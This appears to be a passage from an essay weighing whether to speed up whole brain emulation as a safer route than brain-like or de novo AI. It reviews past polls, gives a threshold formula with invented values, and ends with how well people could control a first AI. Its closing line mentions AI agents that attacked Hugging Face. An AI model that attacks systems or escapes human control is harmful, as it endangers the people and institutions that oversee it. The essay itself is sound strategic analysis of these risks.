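He gives several reasons to expect a large improvement. People would probably want to copy somebody more ethical than themselves, at least while the technology was new and the public was arguing about it. The copies could think faster than anyone else and might also improve their own minds. If an AI were learning values from human feedback, they could give it far more feedback in the same time. And if such a team couldn't build a safe de novo AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to manage it.

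Eth also expects the first transition to be fairly mild, because the world already contains billions of human-level minds and none has taken over. That is reassuring about one emulation running at normal speed, but it offers little reassurance about a million fast copies of one person working together.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which Eth uses as a forecast, supports both sides. In Hanson's scenario, emulations do nearly all the work, and the market selects the most profitable ones. Most would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today, and there is weaker evidence that they would be more trustworthy and better prepared for disasters. But employers rather than ethicists would choose whom to copy, and the economy would be much more competitive than ours, so firms might treat safety work on AI as a luxury. Eth acknowledges this problem, which considerably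 weakens his case unless safety-minded people use the emulations before the market does.

### Research that might favour emulation

Eth responds to the problem of shared ingredients by looking for research that helps emulation more than it helps brain-like AI. Brain-like AI needs the general principles of the brain, while emulation needs the details. He therefore recommends nanoscale neural probes, which would record what happens inside and between cells in a living brain, though nobody has built them yet. He doubts that slicing up dead brains and experimenting on small samples could ever supply enough detail, although Sandberg and Bostrom thought it might.

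He admits that the probes would also help brain-like AI overtake de novo AI, but thinks they would matter more to the race between emulation and brain-like AI. Those two use similar science, so they would probably arrive close together. Suppose brain-like AI is on course to arrive three years before emulation and 20 years after de novo AI. Research that brings emulation forward by five years relative to brain-like AI would put emulation ahead, but the same gain for brain-like AI relative to de novo AI would still leave it 15 years behind.

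The argument is valid for those dates, but in that example de novo AI arrives 20 years before either of the others. The probes would matter only if de novo AI came much later than both. They might also be less selective than Eth hopes, because a device that records changes in living synapses would be excellent for finding out how the brain learns.

Wiring maps could be a better choice. They are useful for emulation and show the brain's connections without revealing its learning rules. Byrnes argued in 2023 that such mapping is good for AI safety.

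### What the polls asked

The Institute and its allies polled people about these questions several times, starting with a workshop at the Singularity Summit in 2009. Salamon reports that the "vast majority" of participants in an informal poll thought emulation would allow a safer start to general AI, but nobody published a count. A participant recalled that nearly everyone, including Yudkowsky and Hanson, hoped emulation would come first, and that the only people who disagreed were working on general AI but not on friendliness. Both groups may have been biased, the dissenters by their profession and the majority because they had chosen to attend an event run by people worried about AI.

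In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, held a conference on machine intelligence and asked participants how similar the first human-level AI would be to the human brain. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. Of the 32 who answered this question, 8 expected an emulation, 12 expected an AI substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected something completely artificial.

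These numbers are compatible with an even split, since samples of 32 people would be at least this uneven about 60% of the time if all three answers were equally popular. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the group was self-selected and included visitors who probably shared one another's views, and advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt". The question was about what people expected, whereas the 2009 poll was about what would be safer, so neither result confirms or contradicts the other.

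In a later poll for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, allowing more than one answer. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book, 46% of the respondents from conferences on general AI picked emulation, but none of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

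The Institute held another workshop over two days after its 2011 summit, and this one produced practical advice. According to readers who quoted its report, the group estimated a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, whether or not its makers had tried to make it friendly. The group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology. The deciding reason was that doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which seemed to lower the chance of success. The report mentioned many shortcomings in how the group had collected its estimates.

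One reader asked whether the same reasoning meant that nobody should speed up de novo AI either. A member of the Institute's staff said yes. (In the same period, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) published recommendations for making a controlled intelligence explosion more likely than an uncontrolled one.)

The advice is consistent with the hopes of 2009, because someone can wish that emulation would come first and still think that funding it would probably lead to something worse. One supporter of the Institute said they would gladly take accurate emulations but didn't see how to get them without unfriendly brain-like AI arriving first.

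Emulation still had supporters more than a decade later. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) names Sandberg, Hanson and Dalrymple, among others. The group reportedly rated emulation high in impact and low in feasibility. If people this interested in emulation doubted its feasibility, their doubt deserves more weight than their enthusiasm about its impact.

### When a push would help

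The disagreement can be reduced to a short formula. Let W be the chance that things go well if emulation comes first, N the chance if brain-like AI comes first, and D the chance if de novo AI comes first. Suppose that money spent on emulation causes some brain-based machine to arrive before de novo AI, and let *q* be the chance that this machine is an emulation. The money helps if

*q*W + (1 − *q*)N > D.

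When W is larger than N, this is the same as

*q* > (D − N) / (W − N).

If D is 14%, as the 2011 workshop estimated, and we use invented values of 30% for W and 5% for N, the push is worthwhile if *q*, the chance that emulation beats brain-like AI, exceeds 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36.

In practice, research money would only change the odds a little. Suppose it lowers the chance that de novo AI comes first by three percentage points. If two of those points go to emulation and one to brain-like AI, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 0.23 percentage points. If one goes to emulation and two to brain-like AI, it falls by 0.02. Eth would support a push only if it didn't raise the chance of brain-like AI at all. With these numbers his condition is stricter than necessary, but it can be applied without knowing N.

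The threshold changes a lot with the guesses:

| W (emulation first) | N (brain-like AI first) | D (de novo AI first) | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 14% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 5% | 14% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 5% | 14% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 5% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 12% | 5% | 14% | no value is enough |

All four inputs are guesses. W and N are invented here, and D is the opinion of a small group, and two of the group's readers thought it far too optimistic. The Oxford poll isn't a reliable estimate of *q*, because a count of people's favourite answers isn't a probability. Of the 20 people who expected something based on the brain, 8 (40%) chose emulation. If one of those 8 had chosen brain-inspired AI instead, the share would be 35% and the recommendation would reverse.

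The formula also leaves out the possibility that decided the matter in 2011, that the push brings everything forward and leaves less time to prepare. In that case, W and N both fall. Lowering them to 25% and 4% raises the threshold from 0.36 to about 0.48.

### The harm done by partial success

A more recent critic argues that emulation research is harmful by default, even though a finished emulation would be worth its risks. The formula assumes that the race ends with some complete machine, but the critic expects most projects to stall long before that, with only partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one neuron behaves over several days. Solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would give AI companies useful parts without giving anyone a trustworthy emulated person.

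Projects might hope to avoid this by copying the brain without understanding it, but they will have gaps in their data. If they fill the gaps by training a network until the model works, they will probably find something that works before they find what the human brain does. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else. A project could also leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn, to avoid revealing them, but a copy that can't learn or form new ideas would be of little use for safety research. Secrecy might help, though a project large enough to emulate a brain would have trouble keeping its methods secret for many years.

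This argument is stronger than the earlier one about shared ingredients because it doesn't depend on anyone completing a brain-like AI. Partial results could make de novo AI arrive sooner. But the evidence for it is weaker. The critic, who isn't a neuroscientist, grants that few ideas may have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't got far enough. That may be true, but we would also see few ideas pass if brain research had little to offer AI companies. The critic also grants that wiring maps may be an exception, and that brain research would do less extra harm if someone else had already extracted the brain's dangerous algorithms.

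### With de novo AI far ahead

Salamon could treat it as an open question whether brain emulation or de novo AI would arrive first. Eth counts the continuation of ordinary machine learning as de novo AI, which puts today's trained networks in that category. These networks already do much of what people hoped general AI would do, while nobody has completely emulated even a worm, and the more hopeful estimates put human emulation a few decades away.

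This makes the value of *q* much less important. Even if emulation were certain to beat brain-like AI, it would still have to beat de novo AI, and money can now hardly change its chance of doing so. With the invented values above, a programme that raised the chance of emulation coming first by 0.1 percentage points, without doing any harm, would raise the chance of a good outcome by less than 0.02 percentage points. Emulation is decades away, so bringing it forward by a few years would probably achieve even less.

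A long halt to AI development, such as MIRI now wants, would reopen the question of whether emulation should come first. If governments agreed to a halt and it lasted for decades, emulation might have time to catch up, and researchers would have to decide again which parts of neuroscience were safe to pursue. But if the halt exempted brain research, people who wanted to build AI could move into neuroscience, which would make brain-like AI more likely to arrive before emulation.

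Salamon also mentioned the reverse order, in which a partly controlled AI helps to develop emulation, and the emulations then help to build a more advanced AI. This order fits present conditions better, because AI already does most of the tracing in brain maps. It requires people to control the first AI well enough and long enough to finish a very difficult project, and not to build the more advanced AI until then.

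Trained networks already offer the speed and copying that she wanted from emulated researchers. A company with a six-month lead could run thousands of them on safety problems day and night. But she wanted emulations because people would have known the originals and had some idea of their values. Nobody knows a trained network in that way, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had speed and numbers.
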